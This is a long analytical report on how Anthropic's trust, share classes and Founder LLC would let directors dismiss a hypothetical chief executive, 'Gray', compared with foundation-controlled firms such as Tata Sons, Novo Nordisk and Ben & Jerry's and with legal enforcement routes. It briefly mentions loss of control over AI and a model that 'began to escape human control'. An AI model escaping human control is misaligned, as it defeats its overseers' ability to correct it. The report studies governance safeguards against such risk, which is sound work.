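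TIME reported that in November 2023 Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured investors and clients that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. His assurance was easier to believe when the trust elected a small minority of the board. Once all four of the trust's seats are full, the directors in them can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon without asking the trustees. However, they still cannot remove the chief executive from the board, which OpenAI's directors did to Altman.

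### Five classes of stock and the Founder LLC

The share offering changed who elects the other three directors. In its prospectus, Anthropic divides its common stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None on general matters | Same as Class A |
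| F | Founder LLC, one share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The trust, one share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Holders of Anthropic's Class N stock can profit from the company's success but cannot vote. Google and Amazon both hold this stock, according to thezvi. If a holder sells a Class N share to an unrelated buyer, the share generally becomes a voting Class A share.

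Class F gives the founders, through the Founder LLC, a fixed 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders own only about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and they could sell most of that stake without losing their voting majority. A judge blocked a similar plan by Cloudflare's founders to separate votes from money because of how an independent committee had negotiated it. Anthropic's founders made their arrangement before the public had bought any shares, and it was disclosed to buyers in the prospectus.

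According to Financial Express, each founder still with the company has one vote in the Founder LLC, and a majority decides how the LLC casts its 50.1% of the vote. Four of the seven founders can therefore outvote all other stockholders combined. If two founders leave, three will be enough. A chief executive who is a founder would then need two allies instead of three, so the departures could strengthen his position.

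*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that the Class F share will disappear once most of the founders are no longer involved. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on, because no other holder will have a built-in majority.

But those staggered terms could make it harder for the trustees to replace a chief executive. The trustees would normally need cause to remove a director early, and disagreeing with them about dismissing Gray would hardly count. If Anthropic's charter makes no exception for the trust, they might have to wait almost three years to replace a director who had just begun a term.

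### The board after the offering

Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company had priced them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Anthropic later announced that it had completed the offering. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) reports that 1.127 billion shares were sold for about $93.5 billion, including 147 million extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion. The remaining amount, nearly $2 billion, went to existing stockholders, identified by WGCU as the seven founders, for 23.6 million shares. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of stock privately.

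The founders' sales did not reduce their 50.1%, which they can now use to elect the three directors the trust does not choose. The preferred stockholders lose their separate seat. When the shares listed, The Tech Portal reported that the trust had four of the seven seats, the same as before.

A vote to dismiss the chief executive therefore looks about as close as it would have been before the offering. The trust's side can win four to three if all four of its seats are full, but can only tie if one is vacant. Before the offering, however, the trust's three directors could have tried to win over the director elected by investors. That director now also depends on the founders for re-election, so she would be harder to persuade if the founders supported Gray.

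After a dismissal, four of the founders could also keep Gray on the board and choose two more directors who wanted him back. Those three would still need a fourth vote to reappoint him, and it could come only from one of the trust's four directors. The trustees should have a replacement director ready before the vote, in case one of those four resigned and left the board deadlocked.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and need not have a fully independent nominating committee. Such committees usually propose candidates for the board. The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on Anthropic's committee, which independent directors would otherwise fill. The trust can still elect whomever it likes to its own four seats.

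In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, written before Anthropic's listing, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance. Public investors cannot remove the trust's directors or outvote the Founder LLC, so they will exert pressure mainly by selling their shares. If the shares fell 30% on the day a chief executive was dismissed, every employee who owned some would soon know how much the dismissal had cost.

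### Who can overrule the trust

This arithmetic holds only if the trust keeps its power to elect directors during a fight. In June, Fortune (2026) described an academic paper's argument that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors, well above half, could terminate the trust, which Fortune called a kill switch.

loops looked for the switch in the charter that applied before the offering and did not find one. That charter let Class T stock turn into ordinary stock only if the trust consented, along with supermajorities of several classes of stockholders. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about an earlier version, reached much the same reading, although its author thought the result "seems crazy" and suspected a misunderstanding.

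The kill switch could still exist, because a trust agreement separate from the charter governs the trustees. That agreement might, for example, let 85% of stockholders dismiss the trustees and appoint new ones. The Class T share would survive as the charter required and still elect four directors, but the new trustees would control it. loops presumed that some large majority could dissolve the trust in this way.

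After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is consistent with the account by loops, who was describing the charter before Anthropic had issued the founders' Class F share or the employees' Class E shares. loops also expected another amendment when the offering closed. Employees seem most likely to get a say through Class E. thezvi says its votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, and that it will expire together with Class F.

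The wording on the prospectus's cover pages fits thezvi's claim but does not prove it. Anthropic writes that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, which leaves room for exceptions. It also says that Class E will vote "only on certain limited matters", without listing them. According to The Standard, the filing provides for what happens if the Class T stock goes away, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Anthropic has clearly planned for the end of the trust's powers, but that wording would also cover trustees who gave them up willingly.

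It seems that loops was right about the old charter and that thezvi is probably right about the new arrangements. How much thezvi's claim matters depends on which of the trust's powers the vote can end, how large a majority it takes, and whether the trustees must agree. If the trustees must agree, the founders and employees cannot overrule them in any ordinary sense.

The size of the required majority would determine how many other votes the founders need. Suppose ending the trust took two-thirds of the general vote. The founders already have 50.1%, so they would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of everyone else's votes. If the threshold were 85%, they would need about 70% of everyone else's votes. An employee vote by class would work differently, but the founders would start from a strong position in any vote that counted Class F.

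Employees' votes could matter a great deal to Gray. When 745 OpenAI employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return in 2023, the directors could legally have refused. If thezvi is right and the trustees' consent is not necessary, Anthropic employees who voted with the founders could legally take away the trustees' power to replace directors. The trustees would have to worry about losing that vote as soon as they started using the power.

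On October 7, 2026, the trust agreement and a Voting Agreement that the trust appears to have signed were both still unpublished. loops thought the Voting Agreement might commit the trust to appointing directors in certain ways. Such agreements can matter as much as a charter, as the one among TradingScreen's stockholders did. loops thought Anthropic might publish both documents as part of the offering, but it is unclear whether it has.

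There is a reasonable case for letting somebody overrule the trustees, because they choose their own successors and no election would remove them if they became foolish or corrupt. Giving that power to a very large majority of people with different interests might be a reasonable safeguard. It would be less reassuring if the chief executive, his co-founders and staff who admire him could form that majority by themselves.

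### How well the design would hold

The design's main strength is that nobody controls Anthropic the way Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Gray would have one of seven votes in the Founder LLC, and even a unanimous Founder LLC could not dismiss the trust's directors by an ordinary stockholder vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* also compares the two companies and notes that Anthropic spreads power among its founders.

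If the trust's four directors dismissed Gray and four of his co-founders agreed, the co-founders could decline to re-elect him as a director, which the trust cannot do. He would lose his board seat as well as his job, and the new chief executive would not have to face him at board meetings.

However, the seven founders left OpenAI together, some of them have known each other for more than a decade, and two are brother and sister. A chief executive who could rely on his sister would need the support of two of the other five. If each of those five decided by tossing a coin, he would get at least two of them 81% of the time. His chances would presumably be higher than that, because they are old friends.

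The founders also have money at stake. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, which reduces what they personally gain from a high share price. They still have reason to care about the price, since a higher one means more money for their charities. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, the Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports.

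Phasing in the trust's powers let Anthropic recruit directors one at a time and let investors see whom the trustees chose before the trust controlled the board. The choices so far have been reassuringly conventional. Hastings ran a large listed company for more than 25 years, and Narasimhan runs another. Staff and investors would find it harder to blame a dismissal by such directors on inexperience, a criticism Ilya Sutskever made of OpenAI's board. But these directors may also be slower than most to dismiss a successful chief executive, because they have been successful chief executives themselves.

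A more serious weakness is that the trustees rely largely on Anthropic to tell them what is going on. The old charter required the company to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. loops presumes that this was meant to let the trust step in through its directors. The rule is useful for catching a chief executive who tries to sell the company's most powerful model, but the trustees would learn nothing from it about Gray, who isn't trying to sell anything. Shah and Fontaine also run other organisations, and would have as much trouble noticing what a report left out as OpenAI's outside directors did.

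The trustees would benefit as much as a board from a small staff, routine interviews and the embedded evaluators' findings, but they would need the company's agreement to get access to its engineers and evaluators.

Few of the people involved have specialised in loss of control over AI, the danger that matters most in Gray's case. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston worried that the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but this danger less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about it. Stubbs has written about whether researchers who use AI can reproduce their results, which is a different subject. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, and neither comes from AI safety research.

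This need not be a serious obstacle, because dismissing a chief executive is mostly a judgment about a person, and Bernanke and his colleagues have plenty of experience of judging people. They can also hire specialists, but they may not know when they need them. A trustee who had followed the argument about AI successors for years would recognise at once what Gray meant at dinner, but one who hadn't might take it for abstract philosophy and never ask him what he would do if a model began to escape human control.

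In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor drafting an opinion article calls the trust the best mechanism left for holding founders to their stated mission, and admits that this is faint praise. The professor fears that the founders' power could in effect surpass the trust's after the offering. Whether this has happened depends mostly on the vote that thezvi describes. If founders and employees can end the trust's power without its consent, the trust can replace a chief executive only when enough of his co-founders or employees would let it. Otherwise, four directors can dismiss him whatever the founders think.

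The trustees can address the simplest weakness themselves by appointing all the directors they are entitled to. Between May and October 2026, they had the right to appoint a majority of the board but remained one director short of it. If Gray had been chief executive then, a tied vote would have kept him in office without any help from the founders.

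## What foundation- and trust-controlled companies outside AI show

Neither Anthropic's trustees nor the OpenAI Foundation is publicly known to have tried to replace a chief executive. Similar bodies have tried to control the leaders of older companies, with mixed results. The charities that own most of Tata Sons, an Indian holding company, saw its chairman removed in 2016, but the charities' own chairman could not stop the company's board from reappointing the next Tata Sons chairman in 2026. A Danish foundation replaced the leaders of the drug company Novo Nordisk in 2025. At Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, the directors responsible for protecting the social mission lost their seats.

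### Cyrus Mistry's removal from Tata Sons

Tata Sons owns stakes in the Tata group's businesses, including Jaguar Land Rover and Tetley Tea. A group of charities called Tata Trusts holds about 66% of Tata Sons' shares. Cyrus Mistry, whose family group held another 18.37%, became executive chairman in December 2012. The executive chairman does the job of a chief executive and also chairs the board.

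On October 24, 2016, the Tata Sons board replaced Mistry with his predecessor, Ratan Tata, who also chaired the Trusts. The Supreme Court of India's *Tata Consultancy Services Limited versus Cyrus Investments Pvt. Ltd. and Ors* (2021) sets out what followed. The board took away only Mistry's executive post and let him decide whether to stay on as a director, which he did. Shareholders of three Tata companies then voted him off their boards, and he resigned from several others before their shareholders could do the same. In February 2017, the shareholders of Tata Sons removed him from its board too.

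Two companies that Mistry controlled took the dispute to a tribunal. They alleged that Ratan Tata treated Tata Sons as his own property and that its directors had become his "puppets". The tribunal dismissed the case in 2018, but in December 2019 an appeal tribunal declared Mistry's removal illegal and ordered Tata Sons to reinstate him. The Supreme Court overturned that order in March 2021, almost four and a half years after the board voted.

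Mistry had considerable legal success during those years but never got his job back. The Trusts had enough shares to win any vote at Tata Sons, and someone who had run the group for two decades took over on the day Mistry left. The quarrel was about business decisions and the Trusts' influence over them, not the Trusts' charitable purposes. The case is therefore good evidence that a controlling charity can make a dismissal last, but weak evidence that it would dismiss someone for the sake of its mission.

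### Why 66% did not decide the vote in 2026

N. Chandrasekaran took over from Ratan Tata in 2017, and his current term ends on February 20, 2027. The Trusts unanimously recommended another term in July 2025, but that agreement broke down, and in February 2026 the board put off the decision. On August 12 Chandrasekaran told the board that he would not seek reappointment. The Trusts accepted this and asked Tata Sons to start looking for a successor.

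On September 17 he changed his mind at the board's request, and the board voted to reappoint him for five years. Mint's *Why Noel is challenging tie-breaker vote that backed Chandra's reappointment* describes how the six directors voted:

| Director | Position | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Noel Tata | Chairs Tata Trusts, which nominated him | Against |
| Venu Srinivasan | The Trusts' other nominee | For |
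| Saurabh Agrawal | Group chief financial officer | For |
| Anita Marangoly George | Independent | For |
| Harish Manwani | Independent, chaired the discussion | For, plus a casting vote |
| N. Chandrasekaran | Executive chairman | Stood aside |

The Trusts' shares had no direct effect on this vote, because each director has one vote, however many shares their nominator owns. As long as the Trusts hold at least 40% of the ordinary shares, they may nominate a third of the board, or two directors on a board of six.

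Under Article 121 of Tata Sons' articles of association (the company's internal rules), a decision that needs a majority of the board also needs a majority of the Trusts' nominees who are present. Noel Tata had clearly lost the vote of the whole board, but the two nominees were tied, and Manwani's casting vote was meant to break that tie.

The Trusts say this was illegal, because a majority of two nominees means both of them. D.Y. Chandrachud, a former chief justice of India, advised Noel Tata that a casting vote can break a deadlock but cannot replace the nominees' majority. Harish Salve, Tata Sons' lawyer, argues that the casting vote is part of the same article and that a split between two nominees should not paralyse the company. A lawyer quoted in Business Standard's *Tata Sons power tussle* thought the Trusts' interpretation better suited the clause's protective purpose.

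That seems right, because the clause would protect the Trusts very little if the chair could supply the nominees' consent whenever they were divided. But on the Trusts' interpretation, either nominee alone can block almost anything the board wants to do. A third nominee would have avoided the problem, since two of the three would make a majority. Salve told the court that the Trusts could have appointed more directors and had created the difficulty themselves.

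The nominees disagreed on the board largely because the trustees behind them disagreed. Srinivasan, who voted against the chairman of the charities that had nominated him, was also a trustee and a vice chairman of the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust, one of the two largest charities in the group. When that trust and a smaller one decided in November to sue Tata Sons, the vote was three to two, with Srinivasan and a fellow trustee against, according to The Daily Jagran's *Tata Trust Vs Tata Sons* (2026).

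The Trusts might still have used their shares to remove Chandrasekaran at a shareholders' meeting. But a charity regulator has barred the Sir Ratan Tata Trust, the other large charity, from holding its own meetings while it looks into a dispute over appointments at the trust. Business Standard's *Inside the Tata Sons power struggle* explains that, under internal rules, the charities therefore cannot call a meeting of Tata Sons' shareholders. *Tata Sons AGM adjourned due to lack of quorum* (Malik, 2026) reports that the company had to adjourn its annual meeting in August because neither large trust was represented.

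The Sir Ratan Tata Trust's missing votes would probably not matter if a valid meeting could take place. The trust owns 23.56% of Tata Sons, according to Mint's *Tata Sons board backs Chandrasekaran's extension*. The other charities own about 42% of the company, which would give them 55% of the remaining votes, enough to defeat Chandrasekaran if they voted together.

### Where the Tata dispute stands

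The Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and the smaller R.D. Tata Trust filed their lawsuits on November 26, 2026, asking the Bombay High Court to declare the reappointment invalid and award them 650 million rupees in damages. The next day the judge refused to stop a board meeting planned for November 30, but ruled that any decisions made there would depend on the outcome of the case. NDTV Profit's *Tata Trusts' Legal Challenge Can Wait* points out that the judge considered only whether the Trusts needed urgent help, not who was right about Article 121.

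At that meeting the directors overruled Noel Tata again. India's central bank had told Tata Sons to comply with rules that include a requirement to list its shares, and he opposes listing. Five of the six directors supported a plan to list, and this time Chandrasekaran himself used the casting vote, according to Hindustan Times' *Tata Sons gets board approval for listing*. The board intends to ask shareholders to approve the listing and Chandrasekaran's new term, but it will not set a date until the Trusts can be properly represented. The court will next hear the case on January 21, 2027.

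The trustees' own positions are also in doubt. Mehli Mistry, a former trustee, has questioned whether Srinivasan and another man meet the requirements for trustees at one of the smaller charities, and has asked Noel Tata to prove that he meets them. The New Indian Express' *Mistry questions eligibility of Tata trustees* reports that a charity official will hear the dispute on January 11.

Still, the Trusts' chairman has one advantage that OpenAI's directors did not have in 2023. Chandrasekaran's term is about to expire, so the people who want to keep him have to win a valid vote. If the court cancels his reappointment and he isn't validly reappointed, he leaves in February without anyone having to dismiss him.

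An AI company could copy this. If Gray needed a majority of his board to renew his appointment every three years, a tied vote would remove him, whereas a tied vote on dismissing him leaves him in office. But fixed terms would put Lena, the executive who wants humans to stay in control, at the same risk. An executive approaching a renewal vote also has a strong reason to please the directors or try to get friendlier ones appointed.

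### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the leadership

Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charity, owns a little over a quarter of the company but controls about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra votes. It holds its shares through an investment company.

By May 2025 Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half in a year, as its American competitor Eli Lilly won customers. On May 16 the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Novo Nordisk Foundation and had run the company for 16 years, began attending board meetings as an observer.

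Jørgensen agreed to stay until a successor was ready. At the end of July the board chose Maziar Mike Doustdar, who ran the company's operations outside the United States. Novo Nordisk also cut its sales forecast that day and its shares fell by more than a fifth, but neither the Foundation nor the board reversed the decision.

The Foundation then sought major changes to the board, because it thought the directors had been too slow to understand what was happening in the American market. Helge Lund, the chair, wanted to add some new directors but keep most of the existing ones. In October, after the two sides failed to agree, Lund and the six other independent directors announced that they would step down. On November 14, shareholders elected the Foundation's candidates, with Sørensen as chair.

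The Foundation replaced the chief executive and most of the shareholder-elected directors in six months. Some investors disliked having one man chair both the Foundation and the company, but they could not outvote the Foundation, which held 77% of the votes. Lund's colleagues left without a fight, presumably because they also knew the Foundation would win a vote.

The Foundation's reasons were all commercial. Part of its purpose is to provide a stable basis for the company's business, so falling sales are themselves a reason for it to step in. Falling sales are also easy to see, and investors who had lost half their money already understood why the Foundation was unhappy. The episode gives no reason to think that the Foundation would have noticed or acted if Jørgensen had privately wanted something harmful while Wegovy sales exceeded expectations.

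### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the sale agreement set up an independent board to look after the ice cream company's social mission. Unilever owned all the shares and took charge of finances and operations. It could also choose the chief executive, but had to consult the board in good faith first.

The arrangement came under strain in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The following year, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream in the West Bank. The Ben & Jerry's board sued, failed to get an emergency order against the sale, and then settled with Unilever.

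In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking its public statements about Gaza. In March 2025 it added that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the social mission, without the board consultation the agreement required. Unilever said it had tried to follow the correct process, but Stever still lost his job. If the board's account is right, Unilever dismissed him for supporting the mission, and the directors responsible for protecting that mission could only challenge the decision in court.

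In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum and kept a 19.9% stake. Magnum set term limits for Ben & Jerry's directors and said that some had become ineligible, in some cases because of alleged misconduct. According to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*, only the chief executive and a director appointed by Unilever remained on the board by January 1, 2026. Magnum argued that finding directors ineligible was different from removing them.

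The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company funds, joined the lawsuit in March 2026. It said Magnum had stopped paying it, while Magnum told Reuters it was committed to funding the charity and had only updated the company's governance (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*).

On August 21 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Magnum welcomed the ruling, and in September, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), it alleged that Anuradha Mittal, the board's former chair, had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Magnum is in a legal fight with her former board, so its claims would need testing before anyone relied on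 them.

Cohen has said the dispute is about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (quoted in Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). This makes it the closest of the four disputes to a conflict over a mission, but the roles are reversed. The directors were loyal to the mission, largely united and supported by a written agreement, but they had no shares, could not choose the chief executive and could not stop the owner from deciding who was eligible to sit on the board. The arrangement had still worked for about 20 years, mostly because Unilever tolerated it.

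Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation are in a much better position, because each holds stock that elects directors. But the rules on who may serve can matter as much as the power to appoint. If a chief executive's allies could introduce a term limit that excluded three uncooperative trustees, they would not need to remove them directly. The Foundation's safety committee also relies on a contract for some of its powers, as Ben & Jerry's directors did.

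### Research on industrial foundations

Industrial foundations are charities or similar bodies that have no owners and control a business. They are common in Denmark, where they control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied them for decades.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite this research to claim that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least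 as well as the rest.

The low turnover among managers could be good or bad news. A foundation may keep an able chief executive whom impatient investors would have fired after one poor year, or it may keep a bad one because it is not paying attention. The companies' decent results suggest that neglect is not the main explanation, but those results measure profit and survival, so they cannot show whether foundations remove executives who depart from a mission.

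Founders also do not hand companies to foundations at random. Suppose that out of 1,000 new companies, 250 survive for 15 years and 100 survive for 40. If founders give only 15-year-old companies to foundations, 40% of those companies (100 out of 250) will reach the age of 40, compared with 10% of all new companies, even if the foundations make no difference. Comparing companies of the same age would remove this error but not others. For example, a founder who plans for the next century may have built an unusually solid company to begin with.

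The Danish setting matters too. A special law governs these foundations, a public authority supervises them, and they cannot easily sell their companies or dissolve themselves. Most have purposes compatible with running a good business, such as keeping the founder's company going and giving away the dividends. Foundations that might have to hold their companies back for the sake of humanity have a harder job, and there are too few of them to study.

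In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than 100 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. They measured the "managerial distance" between each foundation and its company, which is greater when, for example, different people run the two. Companies more distant from their foundations tended to perform better. The researchers suggested that distance makes a foundation's directors look at the company as an outside owner would, instead of defending decisions they had helped to make.

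This is only a correlation, and foundations may simply find it easier to keep their distance from companies that are doing well. Still, it counts against OpenAI's argument that overlapping boards are an advantage, and in favour of Anthropic's choice to keep its trustees off the board. Novo Nordisk has moved in OpenAI's direction by having Sørensen chair both its board and the Foundation's, which could make the Foundation slower to criticise the company.

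### Which features made decisions last

The cases are few and differ in many ways, so a comparison can only be suggestive:

| Case | Votes behind the decision | Directors | Successor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tata Sons removes Mistry, 2016 | United, about 66% | Mostly supportive | Ratan Tata, the same day | Lasted |
| Noel Tata opposes Chandrasekaran, 2026 | About 66%, but divided and unable to meet | The Trusts' nominees split | Search unfinished | Overruled, now in court |
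| Novo Nordisk's Foundation, 2025 | United, about 77% | Replaced when they disagreed | Found in ten weeks | No sign of reversal |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | None, only a contract | Loyal to the mission | Owner's choice | Board lost its seats |

Undivided votes seem to matter most. Owning two-thirds of Tata Sons was enough in 2016 but not in 2026, and the main difference was that the trustees no longer agreed with one another. Outside shareholders can't split the votes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust use to elect directors, but the people who control those votes can disagree, as the Tata trustees did.

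Directors who are loyal to the body that appointed them help a decision last, up to a point. The Trusts could have stopped the vote in September if both nominees had followed Noel Tata. But directors who always obeyed would add nothing to the trustees' judgment, and Anthropic's Class T directors are legally expected to make up their own minds. A sensible compromise is to let the appointing body choose directors who share its purpose and quickly replace any who turn out not to. Novo Nordisk's Foundation could do this. Anthropic's trustees mostly can, at least while their directors do not have staggered terms. OpenAI's Foundation would have to start by replacing its own members on the other board.

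A chief executive who leaves on good terms can make up for a board's lack of planning by staying until it finds a successor. Jørgensen was willing to stay for nearly three months while Novo Nordisk looked for one. Directors who dismiss a chief executive because they no longer trust him can hardly ask him to stay, so they need someone who has already agreed to take over, as Ratan Tata had. Boards usually keep such plans secret, so the public does not know whether OpenAI or Anthropic has one.

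The clearest difference between the AI companies and these others is that an AI company's staff could more easily leave together. If half of Novo Nordisk's scientists had resigned in protest, the company would still have had its patents, its factories and millions of patients who needed its drugs. Tata Sons is a holding company, and a steelworker in Jamshedpur had little reason to walk out over who chaired it. An AI company would keep its models if its researchers left, but competitors could overtake those models within months. A large supplier of computing power could also hire the researchers as a group, as Microsoft offered to do during the staff revolt at OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where the law voids most non-compete agreements, so neither can stop its staff from joining a competitor immediately.

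## Who can enforce the mission when the board does not

Trustees at Tata and directors at Ben & Jerry's went to court after losing disputes inside their companies. If Gray's directors never challenge him, someone outside the board would have to. Several outsiders have some right to act, but nearly all of them can challenge directors or trustees more easily than a chief executive.

### State attorneys general

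A charity has no owners to complain when its directors misuse its assets, and its beneficiaries are often too scattered to sue. American law gives state attorneys general the job of acting on the beneficiaries' behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so this job belongs to Delaware's attorney general, who is elected in a state of about a million people. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

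California's power to enforce the mission comes from a statute on supervising charitable trustees. The memorandum between the California Attorney General and OpenAI cites this statute as the source of the Attorney General's duty to make charities follow their founding documents and to protect their assets. The statute also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, which is why it applies to OpenAI.

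An attorney general who sued over the mission would have to show that the OpenAI Foundation's directors had breached their duties, for example by using its assets for something other than the mission. A poor choice of chief executive would not be enough. Courts in charity cases can block a transaction, order directors to follow the charity's purpose or, after serious misconduct, remove them.

An attorney general can use charity law against Sam Altman more easily than against most chief executives, because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and owes it duties of his own. A court could in principle remove him from that board, but OpenAI Group's directors would normally still decide whether he kept his job as chief executive. The attorney general's power over charities does not apply to Anthropic, because the company is not a charity and its trust is a purpose trust. An attorney general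 could use only the laws that apply to any business. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack seems to rely on such laws, since it asks for an injunction and civil penalties.

The memorandum gives California earlier warning than it would otherwise have. The attorney general must also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in OpenAI Group's mission or to moving either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only when the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. Senior managers of OpenAI Group must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee twice a year. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes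 in governance.

Notice gives an attorney general three weeks to talk the Foundation out of a proposal or ask a court to stop it, but no power to veto it. California's list of changes that require notice does not include dismissing or reinstating a chief executive, or replacing directors. If Gray ran OpenAI Group and his allies filled seats on the Foundation's board as they came free, the Foundation would probably not have to notify California, because the stock, the mission and the headquarters would stay the same.

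Attorneys general also have to consider their own states' interests. OpenAI's first commitment in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California, and the preamble mentions the thousands of jobs the company has created there. An official who wants to keep those jobs might hesitate to ask a court to upend the company. Still, California sued OpenAI about a year after signing the memorandum.

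### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Stockholders who own enough stock can sue a public benefit corporation for striking the wrong balance between profit and its mission, but the public cannot. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute, reproduced in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

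Going public therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to bring these lawsuits. At its offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost $30 billion. Now about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million at that price, are enough, and 200 supporters of a campaign group could reach that total with $10,000 of stock each. OpenAI Group has not yet listed, so a plaintiff would still need 2% of its stock. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the company's valuation as $852 billion, which would make that stake worth about $17 billion. Few holders have that much apart from the Foundation, Microsoft and the largest investors.

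Winning a suit is much harder than qualifying to bring one. If a stockholder sued over the directors' decision to keep Gray, the safe harbour would probably protect directors who had listened to the recording and questioned him. It would be less likely to protect a director whose own firm sold Gray's company $500 million of computer chips a year, because he would not be disinterested.

The likely remedy is also modest. By default, disinterested directors who get the balance wrong would rarely have to pay damages. A judge might order the board to reconsider with proper information, but would be very unlikely to choose a chief executive for it.

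Most stockholders also have little reason to bring such a case. If winning forced out a successful chief executive and the shares fell 30%, plaintiffs with $2 million of stock would lose $600,000. A campaign group might accept that loss, but a pension fund probably would not. The campaigners would need to buy their shares early, because stockholders suing on a company's behalf must normally have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision.

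A company can give such stockholders more information. Under the Delaware Code, its charter or bylaws can require it to issue the board's statement on the public benefit more often than every two years, make the statement public, and use an outside standard or certifier.

### Who can compel the trustees

Anthropic's trust has no beneficiaries who could sue its trustees, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who worked on the design, wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce it, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. They did not say how large or how long, and Anthropic may have changed the terms since.

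The company and its investors are an odd choice to police trustees who are supposed to restrain investors and managers. If Gray were chief executive, his board would decide whether to sue in the company's name, and a board that wanted to keep him would not sue the trustees for failing to replace it. Investors are more likely to sue trustees who cost them money than trustees who let a profitable executive stay.

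Courts also give trustees wide discretion. They usually intervene when trustees act in bad faith, pursue some other purpose or never consider using their powers, but not when trustees consider a question and decide it badly. Trustees who left a board seat empty for two years because they never discussed it would be easier to challenge in court than trustees who heard Gray's recording and decided to do nothing.

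Even a successful case would affect Gray only indirectly. A judge could order the trustees to do their duty or replace them, but the directors would still decide whether to dismiss him. It would help if the trust agreement named an independent enforcer, such as a retired judge with her own budget and the right to read the trustees' minutes. This enforcer would not work for Gray, though someone would still have to choose her.

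### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a donor. He had given it about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, or $38 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Donors usually cannot enforce a charity's purpose after giving money, so Musk had to argue that his gifts came with a purpose attached.

Two main claims went to trial in Oakland in 2026. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had diverted assets given for a charitable purpose to other uses. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, or keeping gains they had no right to. In a further claim, he accused Microsoft of helping with the breach of trust.

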